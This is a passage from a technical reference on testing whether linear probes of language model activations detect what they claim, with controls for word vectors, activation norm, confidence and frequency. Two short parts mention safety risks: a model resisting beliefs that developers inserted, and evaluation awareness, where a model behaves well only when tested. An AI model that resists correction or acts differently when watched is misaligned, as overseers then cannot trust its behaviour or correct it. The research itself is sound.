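Barenholtz then left out one of five continents at a time. Every representation did worse than always predicting the average of the held-out coordinates, with R-squared values from −0.94 to −0.03. Some of this failure was inevitable, because a probe trained without the Americas has hardly any examples that far west and has to extrapolate. But Africa's latitudes lie within the range of the other continents, and the Llama-2 probe's median error for them was still 19.5 degrees, compared with 3 degrees for latitude with a random split.

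The results for time are less discouraging. When probes were trained without deaths from 1600 to 1814, the median error for that period was 97 years for Llama-2 and 183 for GloVe. A probe with no information about the missing period would predict something near the average of the remaining years, and would probably be off by more than 300 years. Both probes therefore placed the unseen period in roughly the right part of the timeline. When the earliest or latest period was left out instead, both had median errors of more than 300 years.

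### A direction for pain

Static vectors can also test claims about a model's internal states. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a representation of pain in 25 open models. They compared pain sentences, such as "The knife slices into my finger. I feel:", with control sentences about fear, negative emotions, bad events, harmless sensations and neutral topics. The pain direction is the difference between the means for the pain and control sentences, with the main sources of variation among the controls removed. On held-out sentences, it separated pain from the controls with an AUROC of 0.91 to 1.00.

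Barenholtz used the same method with averaged static word vectors and got 0.85 to 0.88. An earlier review of the pain result had found that keyword baselines reached at most 0.73 and concluded that the separation was not lexical. The static vectors closed about half of the gap between the keyword baselines and the language models.

The pain direction's low similarity to other negative states was weak evidence too. Its cosine similarity with negative emotion averaged 0.21, but the recipe subtracts sentences about negative emotion, which lowers the similarity. When Tagliabue and colleagues built both directions by subtracting only neutral sentences, the similarity rose to 0.77. Barenholtz found similarities of 0.71 to 0.76 in static vectors.

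Other results separate the models from the static vectors:

- *Excitement*: static vectors barely distinguished pain from intense positive experiences, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.71. The language models separated the two in every case.
- *Different wording*: Tagliabue and colleagues built one direction from natural sentences and another from rigid templates. The two had an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in the language models and 0.14 to 0.30 in four sets of static vectors.
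- *Whose harm*: conversations in which the user mistreats the model scored 1.03 standard deviations higher on the pain direction than conversations in which the user is suffering. In static vectors, the difference ranged from −0.44 to 0.30.

The last result is the most interesting because the two kinds of conversation use similar vocabulary. However, the hostile messages address the model as "you", while suffering users talk about themselves. Tagliabue and colleagues therefore wrote friendly messages that also address the model. These scored −0.03, compared with 0.43 for mistreatment and −0.35 for neutral conversations. Friendly messages raised the score above neutral by about 40% as much as mistreatment did, so some of the effect may come from the model being addressed rather than from harm.

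They also reversed the insults, for instance changing "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot". This removed about half of the pain score's rise over neutral conversations, although nearly all the words stayed the same. That is good evidence that the direction depends on more than vocabulary, but it doesn't show that the direction represents the model's own pain. The activation is taken just before the model replies, so the direction could equally represent the pain of whoever speaks next. Steering would be needed to test whether the direction affects behaviour.

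### Emotions without emotion words

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) built similar directions for 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 12 short stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, and was told not to use the emotion's name or direct synonyms. Each direction is again a difference of means, here between one emotion's stories and the average across emotions, with some unrelated variation removed.

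The original stories are not public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions that another model had written from the same prompt. Averaged word vectors separated each emotion from the others with a mean AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88 on new topics. Their accuracy at choosing among the 12 emotions was 41% to 51%, compared with 11% for always choosing the most common one. Even a direction made from the emotion's name alone had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.80. A story about a man who has lost his job and his wife can contain many words that often occur near "desperate" without using the word itself.

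The ban on emotion words therefore does not rule out a lexical explanation. In a stronger second test, Sofroniew and colleagues used templates such as "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain" and changed only the number, from a safe dose to a dangerous one. The emotion directions responded to the change.

Averaged word vectors can't reproduce such a response in general, because of how they add up. If a text has $n$ words with vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$, its score on a direction $d$ is

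$$d \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d \cdot x_i$$

With static vectors, each word contributes a fixed amount to the score, regardless of the other words. Changing 500 to 8,000 therefore shifts the score by the same amount in a sentence about milligrams of Tylenol as in one of the same length about steps walked. If the score along a model's direction for alarm rises in the Tylenol sentence but not in the steps sentence, that direction must rely on how the words combine. For the same reason, a tie between the model and static vectors is informative only if the test includes cases where context could affect the result.

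### Why word associations form maps

The success of static vectors might suggest that the map in Llama-2 is an illusion. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, give a reason to think otherwise. Their theory starts from how often two words $i$ and $j$ occur together compared with chance:

$$M_{ij} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

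Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability of finding both words in the same stretch of text, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate probabilities. Earlier work showed that algorithms such as Word2Vec learn the strongest patterns in this table. Karkada and colleagues add the assumption that, for words on a continuum, $M_{ij}$ depends only on the distance between them. For example, April appears with May about as often, relative to chance, as October appears with November.

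The strongest patterns in such a table are waves. For months, the first two coordinates of month $t$ are proportional to $\cos(2\pi t/12)$ and $\sin(2\pi t/12)$, which puts the months on a circle in calendar order. Years form an open curve, and places form a curved sheet. A linear probe can recover a date or a latitude by adding up these waves, and its error shrinks as it gets more of them. The predicted shapes matched those in word vectors and language models.

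The map also reflects how its words co-occur with words outside it. Karkada and colleagues deleted all the co-occurrences between months from their Wikipedia statistics, and the months still formed a circle. The use of words such as "ski" and "beach" also varies with the season, so the months' associations with them are enough to restore the order.

The proofs apply to word-vector algorithms, which cannot use context. In language models, context can improve the geometry. When a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the circle becomes rounder from layer to layer.

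If the theory is right, Gurnee and Tegmark's two alternatives are not really opposed, since statistics about which words occur together can themselves contain a map. The map would also be blurry. If association falls off exponentially with distance on a repeating continuum, the $n$th wave has an amplitude proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma^2\pi^2n^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the range of the association, on a scale where the whole continuum has length 2. With $\sigma = 1$, the second wave has only 27% of the first wave's variance, and the third has 12%. The broad outline dominates and fine detail is faint.

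We would therefore expect poor ordering within countries from either a blurry map or a list of countries. Leaving a country out of the probe's training data distinguishes the two better, because unrelated country labels would provide no information about where to place the missing country. The error for held-out countries was 0.164, compared with 0.5 for guessing, which suggests that the model has a blurry map, or at least labels for larger regions.

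## Ruling out activation size, confidence and word frequency

Static word vectors cannot explain the training-order result of Krasheninnikov and colleagues, because the nonsense names in that experiment had no earlier associations for a word vector to summarise. But a name that appeared recently in training may still produce a larger activation, or more confidence about the next token. A probe could score well by picking up such differences, without detecting a record of when the model learned the name.

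### How a single number can carry a label

The size, or norm, of an activation is its length as a vector, $\lVert h \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_j h_j^2}$. A linear probe cannot square anything, so it might seem unable to read the norm. It can, however, if all the activations point in roughly the same direction. Write $h = ru$, where $r$ is the norm and $u$ is a vector of length one. The probe's score is then

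$$s = w \cdot h + b = r\,(w \cdot u) + b$$

If $u$ is nearly the same for every input, so is $w \cdot u$, and the score depends almost entirely on the norm $r$. In one of Krasheninnikov's models, activations for different names had an average cosine similarity of about 0.98 at the next-to-last token of the prompt, so a linear probe could recover the norm there almost directly.

Loss can indicate when a model saw a text during training, because memory of the text fades. *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (Potts, 2026) describes an experiment in which a researcher inserted a new text into the training of OLMo-2 7B, an open model. The loss on that text fell from about 2.74 to 2.48 within 25 training steps, then rose to between 2.50 and 2.55 over the next 175. The texts that a model saw last therefore tend to have the lowest loss. After 80,000 steps of another training run, the loss was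 highest on text from step 5,000 and progressively lower on text from steps 25,000, 50,000 and 75,000. A model that had trained on its data in a different order did not show this pattern.

For single texts, the effect is tiny. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, used it to test whether one model derives from another. The rank correlation between a text's likelihood and its place in the training order was typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so they pooled up to a million short sequences. If both quantities are roughly normal, even a correlation of 0.1 places a text in the correct half of training only about $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(0.1)/\pi \approx 53\%$ of the time. Pooled, the signal was strong enough to suggest that Pythia-2.8B-deduped, a popular research model, had trained on a different version of its dataset from the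 one in its documentation. (Labels for hidden metadata often come from such documentation.)

Pretraining shows a model an enormous number of texts, mostly once. Fine-tuning on a few thousand invented names, one batch after another, could leave much larger differences in loss than pretraining does, and a linear probe can recover something close to the loss. The blog post *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions* describes a quick test on Llama-3.2-1B, the model Krasheninnikov and colleagues used. A linear map from the activation at each token recovered the logit the model had just given that token (its raw score as a possible next token, before conversion to a probability). The R-squared was above 0.6 in the second half of the layers, except the last one. The post suggests that this might explain the training-order result, if more recent data has a lower loss.

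Word frequency could also explain why a probe for facts about the world succeeds. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports that larger countries appear more often in training data, with a correlation of 0.62 between the logarithms of area and number of mentions. By the same formula as before, someone who always picked the more frequently mentioned of two countries would pick the larger one about 71% of the time. A probe for area could therefore partly succeed by reading frequency.

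### Three checks on suspect numbers

The easiest check is to train a classifier on the suspected confounds alone, using the same data split as the probe. In a run with two training batches, Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured the activation norm at the last token of the prompt. It averaged 15.43 for names from the early batch and 16.14 for those from the late batch, a difference of 0.635 standard deviations. If both groups are normally distributed with equal spread, the best cutoff classifies $\Phi(0.635/2) \approx 62\%$ of names correctly, where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$. This is above chance but far below the 90% that their probes reached in the six-batch run. A full version of this check would combine all the suspected confounds and let the classifier use nonlinear effects and interactions, since two weak statistics can be informative together.

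Balancing, which the team in the company-reports example used for length, goes further and removes the statistic's relationship to the label from the data. If the statistic has many possible values, the researcher sorts the examples into bins and keeps equal numbers from each class in every bin.

A third option, regressing out, keeps all the data and changes the activations. For each coordinate $j$, the researcher fits a line that predicts the activation from the statistic $z$, then subtracts the prediction:

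$$h'_j = h_j - (\alpha_j + \beta_j z)$$

A new probe then has to work from what remains. Barenholtz did the same with country labels to look for local geography. Fitting $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ only on the training split prevents leakage from the test data. Kuditipudi and colleagues used a simple, related method on likelihoods. They subtracted each text's log-likelihood under an independent reference model, because some texts are easier than others for any model to predict. With this change, they needed only about a tenth as many queries to reach comparable p-values.

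Regressing out a confound removes only linear relationships. Suppose a model is moderately confident about late names and either very confident or very unsure about early ones, so that average confidence is the same for both groups. Regression may then remove nothing useful, even though confidence still separates the groups. Balancing handles this case because it matches the groups on the whole distribution of confidence, not just the average, but it discards data.

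All three checks can also remove part of the signal being tested. If a model is more confident about a name because it learned the name recently, confidence is part of how the model carries information about training order. If a probe then fails after balancing on confidence, that weakens the claim that the model keeps a separate timestamp, but training order would still be decodable. The problem is worse with frequency, because models generally know more about things they have read about more often.

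### Six batches of invented names

The six-stage experiment in *Fresh in memory* used 2,600 people per batch. For each person, the model trained on four of six question-and-answer pairs, which covered facts such as occupation or century of birth and used a random five-character string as the person's alias. The researchers then put each alias into a new question, such as "What does xyzab mean?", and recorded the activations without giving an answer.

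Besides training probes, they averaged the activations for each batch. In a suitable two-dimensional view, the six averages lay on a straight line in the exact order of training. Individual names overlapped heavily, and the plane that best fitted the six averages accounted for only about 1% of the total variance in the activations. Consistent with the ordering, probes were less accurate at distinguishing neighbouring batches than distant ones. The lines from separate fine-tuning runs were also roughly parallel, even though each run used new random names, so the direction was probably already present in the model before fine-tuning.

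The three sanity checks from the first part of this reference all gave 50%, which rules out several confounds. The model without fine-tuning was given the same strings, so their spelling cannot reveal the batch. The model trained on a shuffled mixture learned the same facts, so differences in content between the batches cannot explain the score. Shuffling the probe's labels showed that the procedure itself did not leak the answer. But none of these checks rules out norm or confidence, because training in sequence could itself give late names larger activation norms than early ones or make them more predictable, and removing the sequence would remove those differences too.

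### Balancing thirteen statistics

To test this, Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned a model on two batches and chose 13 statistics that might distinguish them. Six describe the activation: its norm, largest value, mean, standard deviation, skewness (lopsidedness) and kurtosis (weight of the tails). The other seven describe the logits: their mean, standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis, the largest logit, the logsumexp (a measure of the logits' overall level), and the entropy of the output, which is low when the model puts most of its probability on a few tokens.

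For the six activation statistics, the procedure works like this:

1. Compute all six statistics for every name in the probe's training data, at one token position.
2. Divide the range of each statistic into $N$ bins, so that every name falls into one of $N^6$ joint cells. The researchers tried values of $N$ from 5 to 75.
3. In each cell, keep equal numbers of early and late names. Cells that hold names from only one batch drop out.
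4. Train one probe on the balanced names, a second on a random subset of the same size, and a third on everything, and score all three on the same held-out names.

Joint cells matter because two groups can match on each statistic separately and still differ in how those statistics occur together. For instance, late names might have high kurtosis only when their norm is also high.

Matching on several statistics at once reduces the amount of usable data. With 15 bins per statistic, six statistics give $15^6 = 11{,}390{,}625$ cells. If 8,000 early and 8,000 late names were spread evenly over them, we would expect only $8{,}000 \times 8{,}000 / 11{,}390{,}625$, or about 6, early-late pairs to share a cell, and almost the whole dataset would be lost.

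Fortunately the statistics are far from independent. For an activation with $d$ numbers, mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$,

$$\lVert h \rVert^2 = d\,(\mu^2 + \sigma^2)$$

so the mean and standard deviation already fix the norm. That leaves roughly $15^5 = 759{,}375$ cells, and about 84 pairs under the same even spread. Real values also cluster in the middle of their ranges, so many more names survive in practice. Using 5 bins gives only 15,625 cells and keeps more data, but early and late names can then still differ within a wide bin.

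The second probe is necessary because of this loss of data. A probe trained on a few hundred names will usually do worse than one trained on thousands, even if the original probe didn't rely on the statistic. The original result is weakened only to the extent that the balanced probe does worse than the equally small random one.

At most token positions, balancing lowered probe accuracy little more than random downsampling did. Balancing the activation statistics lowered it more at two or three of the last ten positions. Balancing the logit statistics did so at two of those positions, but by a larger amount. Two tokens before the end of the prompt, the activation norm averaged 11.31 in both batches and probes were still about 70% accurate, so a difference in average norm can't explain their accuracy there. The norm difference was also inconsistent across positions, since early names had slightly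 larger norms four tokens before the end, while late names had larger norms at the end.

The blog post's explanation concerns the tokens the model has already read, which single-position statistics could miss. Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore balanced on the likelihood of the preceding tokens and the model's uncertainty as it read them. This had almost no effect at most positions, which is fairly strong evidence against the loss as the main explanation. They also generated 20 continuations of up to ten tokens from each position and balanced on how uncertain and varied the continuations were. Accuracy fell by several percentage points at most positions, so confidence about what comes next seems to account for a little of the signal.

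The design has two gaps. First, the activation and logit statistics were balanced in separate experiments, because using 15 bins for all 13 at once would create about two quadrillion cells. Some combination of size and confidence could therefore still contribute. Second, only the probes' training data was balanced. The norms still differ between early and late names in the held-out data, so a probe direction that happens to overlap with the norm could score higher because of it. A balanced test set would be an easy way to settle this. Neither gap looks large enough to account for most of the effect, and the authors are suitably modest in writing that they "couldn't fully explain the effect" with simple statistics.

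### Recency or familiarity

If a probe still works after these checks, it is detecting something other than activation size or confidence, but not necessarily a timestamp. Names from later batches could be more familiar to the model because there has been less training since then to overwrite what it learned about them. A timestamp and familiarity would both put the six batches in the same order.

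One result suggests that familiarity may be the explanation. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that the direction separating names the model had seen from names it had never seen also arranged the six batches in order of training. If there is a single scale from "never seen" to "seen just now", the early batches would lie nearer the unseen end.

More training on old material can help separate the possibilities. If a name's position reflected when the model was *first* trained on it, later exposure should not change that position. The researchers continued training for 30 epochs (passes through the data) on all the batches mixed together, which re-exposed the model to every name and did not reward it for keeping the batches apart. Afterwards, probes could still tell early names from late ones. Recency of last exposure cannot easily explain this, since the model had by then seen every name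 about equally recently. A lasting trace of first exposure would explain it, but so would a difference in familiarity that remained after the 30 epochs.

Training longer on one early batch would be more informative, because it changes the amount of exposure but not the order. The batch should move towards the recent end if the model represents familiarity, and stay where it was if the model represents a timestamp.

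In another experiment, every name appeared in both stages but with different types of question, so the model might learn a person's date of birth in the first stage and occupation in the second. This gave all names the same exposure. Probes correctly identified a question's stage only about 60% of the time, even though the model had trained on those same questions, and mixed training erased the signal completely. The model therefore seems to carry information about how recently a *name* appeared in training but very little about when a particular sentence appeared, so "when it learned something" is too broad a description of what it represents.

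The model could also be trained to report the order. After further fine-tuning on which stage a name came from, a two-stage model answered correctly for 79.8% of names not used in that fine-tuning. The model's own later computations can therefore use the information, as an outside probe can. But the fine-tuning trained the model to extract it, much as fitting trains a probe, and the researchers do not claim that models use it in ordinary operation.

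This distinction matters for a risk that Krasheninnikov and colleagues speculate about, that a model could detect and resist beliefs developers had recently inserted. Familiarity might be enough to pick out a new set of invented names, but it would be a poorer guide when the inserted belief concerns something the model has read about thousands of times. The experiments also cover only models of up to 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on two artificial datasets, and pretraining shuffles its data instead of presenting it in separate batches.

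### Frequent facts have more linear representations

The invented names within each stage also appeared equally often, which real names never do. For a probe trained on real people and places, frequency in the training data is one of the most plausible confounds and one of the hardest to measure, because few developers publish their data.

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, used three models whose data is public and counted how often some 10,000 names and terms occurred in it. They then asked how well a linear map could imitate each model's recall of facts. Take "Miles Davis plays the trumpet". Let $s$ be the activation at "Miles Davis" in a middle layer and $o$ the final activation, from which the model predicts "trumpet". For each type of fact, such as musicians' instruments or countries' capitals, they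 used 8 examples to build one map

$$o \approx Ws + b$$

Their main score, causality, is the share of cases in which editing $s$ based on this map changes the model's answer to a chosen alternative, such as "guitar" for Miles Davis.

The score correlated strongly with how often subjects and answers occurred together (0.82), and less strongly with the frequency of subjects alone (0.66) or answers alone (0.59). Once the pairs in a type of fact occurred together often enough on average, causality was reliably above 0.9, whether the model was early or late in training. The threshold was between 1,000 and 2,000 times for models with 6 and 7 billion parameters, and about 4,400 times for one with 1 billion.

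This is a correlation across about two dozen types of fact, and Merullo and colleagues did not change the frequencies themselves. It still gives reason to be careful with comparisons. If a linear method works for capitals and fails for constellations, the difference may come mostly from frequency rather than from geography or astronomy. Stars and their constellations occurred together only about 21 times on average. A single linear map did not capture OLMo-7B's knowledge of these pairs. Causality was 44%, even though the model named the right constellation 84% of the time when the prompt included a few examples.

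Merullo and colleagues also worked in the reverse direction, predicting frequency from how linear a model's representations were. They trained the predictor on one model and tested it on another, using types of fact left out of its training. The table gives the share of predictions within a factor of ten of the true count.

| Predictor uses | Answer alone, tested on GPT-J | Answer alone, tested on OLMo | Subject and answer together, tested on GPT-J | Subject and answer together, tested on OLMo |
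|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linearity scores | 65% | 49% | 76% | 68% |
| Confidence and accuracy | 42% | 41% | 66% | 60% |
| Average frequency only | 31% | 41% | 57% | 67% |

These figures have spreads of around 7 to 17 points, so only the first column shows a clear advantage for linearity. Single predictions can also be far off. Princess Diana occurs 27,094 times in GPT-J's data, but the predictor estimated 5,826 from the fact that she was Prince William's mother, and 131 from the same fact about Prince Harry.

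Even so, confidence was a poor stand-in for frequency in the first column, so balancing a dataset on confidence does not balance it on frequency. Frequency needs its own control. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how models' output layers develop, compares its word categories with sets of words matched for frequency, length and the norm of each word's output vector.

### Known names and frequent names

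Word frequency matters for a well-known claim about self-knowledge. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signs that a model recognises the people and things it can recall facts about. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled an entity "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right and "unknown" if it got all of them wrong, and they left out everything in between.

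They did not train an ordinary probe. They used sparse autoencoders, which approximate each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each of these directions is called a latent, and is active when its weight in the sum is above zero. For every latent, they computed

$$\text{separation} = \frac{\text{known entities that activate it}}{\text{all known entities}} - \frac{\text{unknown entities that activate it}}{\text{all unknown entities}}$$

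and chose the latent with the best score on its *worst* entity type. This guards against a latent that only recognises, say, basketball players. They ran the same search in reverse for unknown entities. The winning latents responded as hoped to examples such as "Michael Jordan" and the misspelt "Michael Joordan", or "12 Angry Men" and the non-existent "20 Angry Men".

A frequency detector would fit all these examples equally well, because famous names are frequent and misspelt or invented ones are rare. Models also recall facts about popular subjects more often. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) measured popularity by Wikipedia page views and found that a model recalled the correct fact for 5% of the least popular subjects and 52% of the most popular. Page views are a reasonable substitute for training-data counts, since *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments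 in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the two correlate strongly in OLMo's public training data.

Imagine 100 subjects from each of these two groups. Of the 57 that the model gets right, 52 are popular, and of the 143 that it gets wrong, 95 are obscure. A rule that knows nothing about a subject except which group it belongs to would have an AUROC of

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{52}{57} + \frac{95}{143}\right) \approx 0.79$$

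Including subjects of middling popularity would probably lower this figure, and a finer measure of popularity would raise it. Either way, a "known entity" feature needs to beat a substantial baseline. The 48 of the 100 popular subjects that the model was wrong about are a better place to look for evidence, because they are frequent but the model doesn't know them.

Steering does not rule out word frequency as an explanation. When Ferrando and colleagues added the "unknown" latent to the activations of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model refused to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and random latents did not have the same effect. Adding the latent could also make the model refuse to answer about a famous player. This is good evidence that the direction affects refusals, but a model could refuse because a name is rare.

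*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) compares famous, obscure and invented athletes in a family of Polish language models, using a single measure of how dispersed an activation is. This measure separated famous from obscure athletes with an AUROC of 0.971 to 1.000. Counting the tokens in each name gave only 0.694 with one model's tokenizer and 0.518 with another's, so odd spelling is not the main explanation. A measure that tracked only familiarity should not separate obscure from invented athletes, but this one did so with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.82. The wording of the names may therefore affect the measure, unless the models were slightly familiar with the obscure athletes.

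The results for the famous athletes alone are more informative. Under the strictest marking, the smallest model answered correctly for none of the 42 athletes, and the largest for 19. A signal can evidently indicate that a name is famous even in a model that cannot recall the facts about that person. This is evidence against interpreting the signal as knowledge, and frequency remains a plausible explanation.

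*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) provides evidence against the frequency explanation in some models. A probe that detects frequency should give higher scores to more popular entities. In two Polish-adapted model families, probe scores did rise with popularity, with average rank correlations of 0.28 to 0.57. In Gemma-4 and Qwen3, the correlation was at most 0.11, although the probes still separated real entities from invented ones. At least in those two families, the probe does not simply count mentions. It could still detect frequency crudely, by responding to any name above some minimum number of mentions, and popularity only approximates how often a name appeared in the training data.

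The invented names in *Fresh in memory* give cleaner evidence that the seen-unseen direction isn't just a count of mentions. If every batch had the same number of passes, the names appeared equally often, yet their positions on the direction differed by batch. The direction must then reflect something else too, such as how much of the original learning has survived. It may not be the same direction as Ferrando's latents, which came from other models and another method.

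"Familiar" is thus a safer label than "known" or "frequent" for what these features detect. To defend "known", a researcher could take a model with public training data, count the mentions of each entity, and pair entities that occur equally often but where the model knows about only one of them. For example, a player with 500 mentions and two correct answers from the model would be paired with a player with 500 mentions and none. A latent that still separated such pairs would be tracking more than frequency.

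## Varying source or format while the content stays the same

Two basketball players with the same number of mentions still differ in many other ways. Researchers who can choose or write their own inputs can run a stronger test by keeping the content fixed and varying only the source or the format.

### Paired and crossed designs

In a paired design, every item appears twice, once with each label. For example, a researcher photographs the same scene with two cameras, or puts two different introductions in front of the same question. Suppose the probe's score for item $i$ is the sum of a part $c_i$ that depends on the content and a part $t$ that depends on the label. Comparing the two versions removes the content:

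$$s_i^{+} - s_i^{-} = (c_i + t) - c_i = t$$

Pairing controls only for what the two versions share. If one camera always takes sharper pictures, a probe trained to identify the camera may be detecting sharpness instead.

A crossed design separates such a confound from the label by including every combination of the two. Suppose a researcher wants a probe to distinguish tests from real requests but suspects that it relies on benchmark format, such as multiple choice. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each of two idealised probes would flag as tests.

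| The probe responds to | Test, benchmark format | Test, free-form | Real request, benchmark format | Real request, free-form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Format | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Most datasets consist mainly of benchmark-format tests and free-form requests, on which the two probes give identical results. Their results can differ only on free-form tests and benchmark-format requests.

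Two averages summarise the outcome. Let $m$ be the percentage flagged, with subscripts T for tests, R for real requests, B for benchmark format and F for free-form:

$$\text{label effect} = \tfrac12\left[(m_{TB}-m_{RB})+(m_{TF}-m_{RF})\right]$$

$$\text{format effect} = \tfrac12\left[(m_{TB}-m_{TF})+(m_{RB}-m_{RF})\right]$$

The label probe has a label effect of 100 and a format effect of 0, and the format probe has the reverse. Real probes usually fall between the two.

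The four groups should also come from the same material. If each comes from its own dataset, the probe can learn to recognise the datasets instead.

### Traces of the camera

Image encoders, which turn a picture into a vector, suit these designs because a researcher can process the same picture in several ways. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders: What does CLIP know about your camera?*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 encoders of three kinds. Supervised encoders learn to classify images, self-supervised encoders learn from images without labels, and vision-language encoders such as CLIP learn to match images with captions.

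For image processing, they gave each training picture a random setting, such as one of six JPEG compression settings, and fitted a linear probe to predict it. They then tested the probe on new pictures, each in all six versions. A probe that responded only to content would give the same answer for all six versions and be right for exactly one, so content could not raise its score above chance.

The camera that took a photo can't be changed afterwards, so Ramos and colleagues studied camera traces by collecting 356,459 Flickr photos with their stored camera data. They put all of each photographer's pictures in either the training set or the test set, and masked the central 95% of every picture. If the mask covers 95% of the area, a picture 224 pixels wide keeps a frame about three pixels thick. With this mask, the encoders could no longer recognise the objects in a standard set of labelled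 images.

| Trace | Possible values | Guessing | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 6 | 17% | Over 80% with the best vision-language encoders |
| Sharpening | 3 | 33% | Over 80% with the best vision-language encoders |
| Resizing | 3 | 33% | Over 80% with the best vision-language encoders |
| Interpolation method in resizing | 4 | 25% | The hardest to predict, but well above chance with the best encoders |
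| Camera manufacturer | 9 | 11% | Over 20% with every vision-language encoder, over 30% with some |

Vision-language encoders generally retained the most information about processing, and self-supervised encoders the least. The differences were smaller for camera traces, and a self-supervised encoder retained the most about some of them. Exposure, aperture, light sensitivity and focal length were also decodable above chance.

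The camera results are less secure than the processing results. Accuracy was higher without the mask, which suggests that some cameras are associated with certain kinds of scene. The thin frame left by the mask can still show blue sky along the top edge, so masking reduces this confound but doesn't eliminate it.

To remove differences in scene content, Ramos and colleagues took 730 pairs of photos, each showing the same object or scene from the same angle, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Instead of training a probe, they ran a search test in which they compared vectors to find a photo's partner among other pictures. Every encoder did worse when the other pictures came from the same type of camera as the starting photo, and an encoder with a nearly perfect success rate could fall below 85%. The scene can't explain this difference, but the age of the device could,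 because all the smartphones dated from 2018 or later and all the other cameras from 2014 or earlier.

Vision-language encoders seem to retain so much information about processing and cameras partly because they are trained without the heavy distortions common in self-supervised training. Those distortions randomly change colours and blur pictures, which teaches an encoder to ignore such changes. Ramos and colleagues trained a CLIP-style model with and without them. The distortions greatly reduced the accuracy of probes for processing, and had a smaller and less consistent effect on probes for camera traces. This is better evidence than a comparison of finished encoders, which also differ in size and training data. However, the vision-language model SigLIP retains less about JPEG compression even without heavy distortions, so other factors probably matter too.

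### Human or AI author

For text, source and content are harder to separate, because an author's style is part of the text. Laubrock, whose language models often ranked human and AI texts backwards, used three German collections that pair human texts with AI versions. The first contains chat messages written by students and by two language models on the same topics, with the models sometimes imitating the student's style. The second contains newspaper articles and AI versions built from the same facts, and the third contains 119 textbook chapters, each with one human and one AI summary. Because the AI chat messages differed in length from the human ones, Laubrock cut every message to 25 words.

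To keep the probes from recognising topics, Laubrock held out each human original together with all the texts derived from it. When Laubrock shuffled the labels within these groups, the average AUROC fell to 0.50.

The table gives AUROCs for the real labels. The original figures for the probes and for word frequencies on the chats are sensitivities ($d'$), which convert to AUROC by $\text{AUROC} = \Phi(d'/\sqrt2)$.

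| Collection | Probe, median over models | Word frequencies alone |
|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Newspaper segments | 0.97 | At least 0.99 |
| Textbook summaries | Above 0.99 | At least 0.99 |

Pairing the texts ruled out topic as a confound, but a text-only baseline still matched or beat the probe. On the chats, even a probe on each text's average input vector, taken before the model had processed any context, reached about 0.85. The probe can decode authorship, but ordinary vocabulary also predicts it, so the probe's success is not evidence that the models compute anything special about authorship.

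The probes also transferred poorly between collections. When Laubrock trained them on newspaper segments and applied them to the chats, their AUROC was about 0.34 to 0.37 in the Gemma and Qwen models, well below chance. Features that marked AI writing in the news evidently marked human writing in the chats. Probes trained on the chats and applied to the news did better than chance, but their AUROC was only roughly 0.60 to 0.73. "Decodes AI authorship" is therefore too broad a description, because each probe decoded how one set of AI texts differed from one set of human texts.

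### Random strings as sources

An earlier experiment removed style altogether by using meaningless strings as sources. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on facts about famous people under invented aliases, a method that *Fresh in memory* later adapted. The training data also included definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is a tag that identifies the source and "xyz" is the alias for Cleopatra.

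Definitions with one tag were reliable because the training questions about xyz, an alias for Cleopatra, had answers that were true of her. Definitions with a second tag were unreliable because the answers did not fit the person named. In a second stage, the model trained on new definitions, some with each tag, but no questions. It then answered questions about the new aliases in line with their definitions more often when the definitions carried the reliable tag. The experiment used 20 random seeds, each with new tags and a new division of people, so neither the spelling of the tags nor the choice of people can explain the difference.

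The team also ran a crossed version, in which some definitions with the usually reliable tag were wrong and some with the usually unreliable tag were right. The model did not distinguish between the tags when they did not predict correctness. But when they predicted it 95% of the time, the model absorbed wrong definitions with the reliable tag more than correct definitions with the unreliable one.

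To find out whether the model retrieves the source when it answers, the team trained linear probes on activations from questions that mentioned an alias but no tag. The probes had to predict which tag had accompanied the alias in training, and were tested on aliases they had not seen. They failed when the definitions were ordered tag, alias, name, but succeeded when the order was alias, tag, name. The tags affected learning in both cases, so a source can change what a model learns even when a linear probe cannot later recover the source from the model's activations.

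The successful probes are also ambiguous, because the tag in their training data always matched whether the definition was correct. The probes could therefore be detecting either the tag or the correctness of the definition.

### The claim that probes detect tests

Another difference in source is whether a prompt comes from a test or a real user. Researchers call a model's ability to tell the difference "evaluation awareness", and they worry that a model with this ability could behave well only when someone is testing it.

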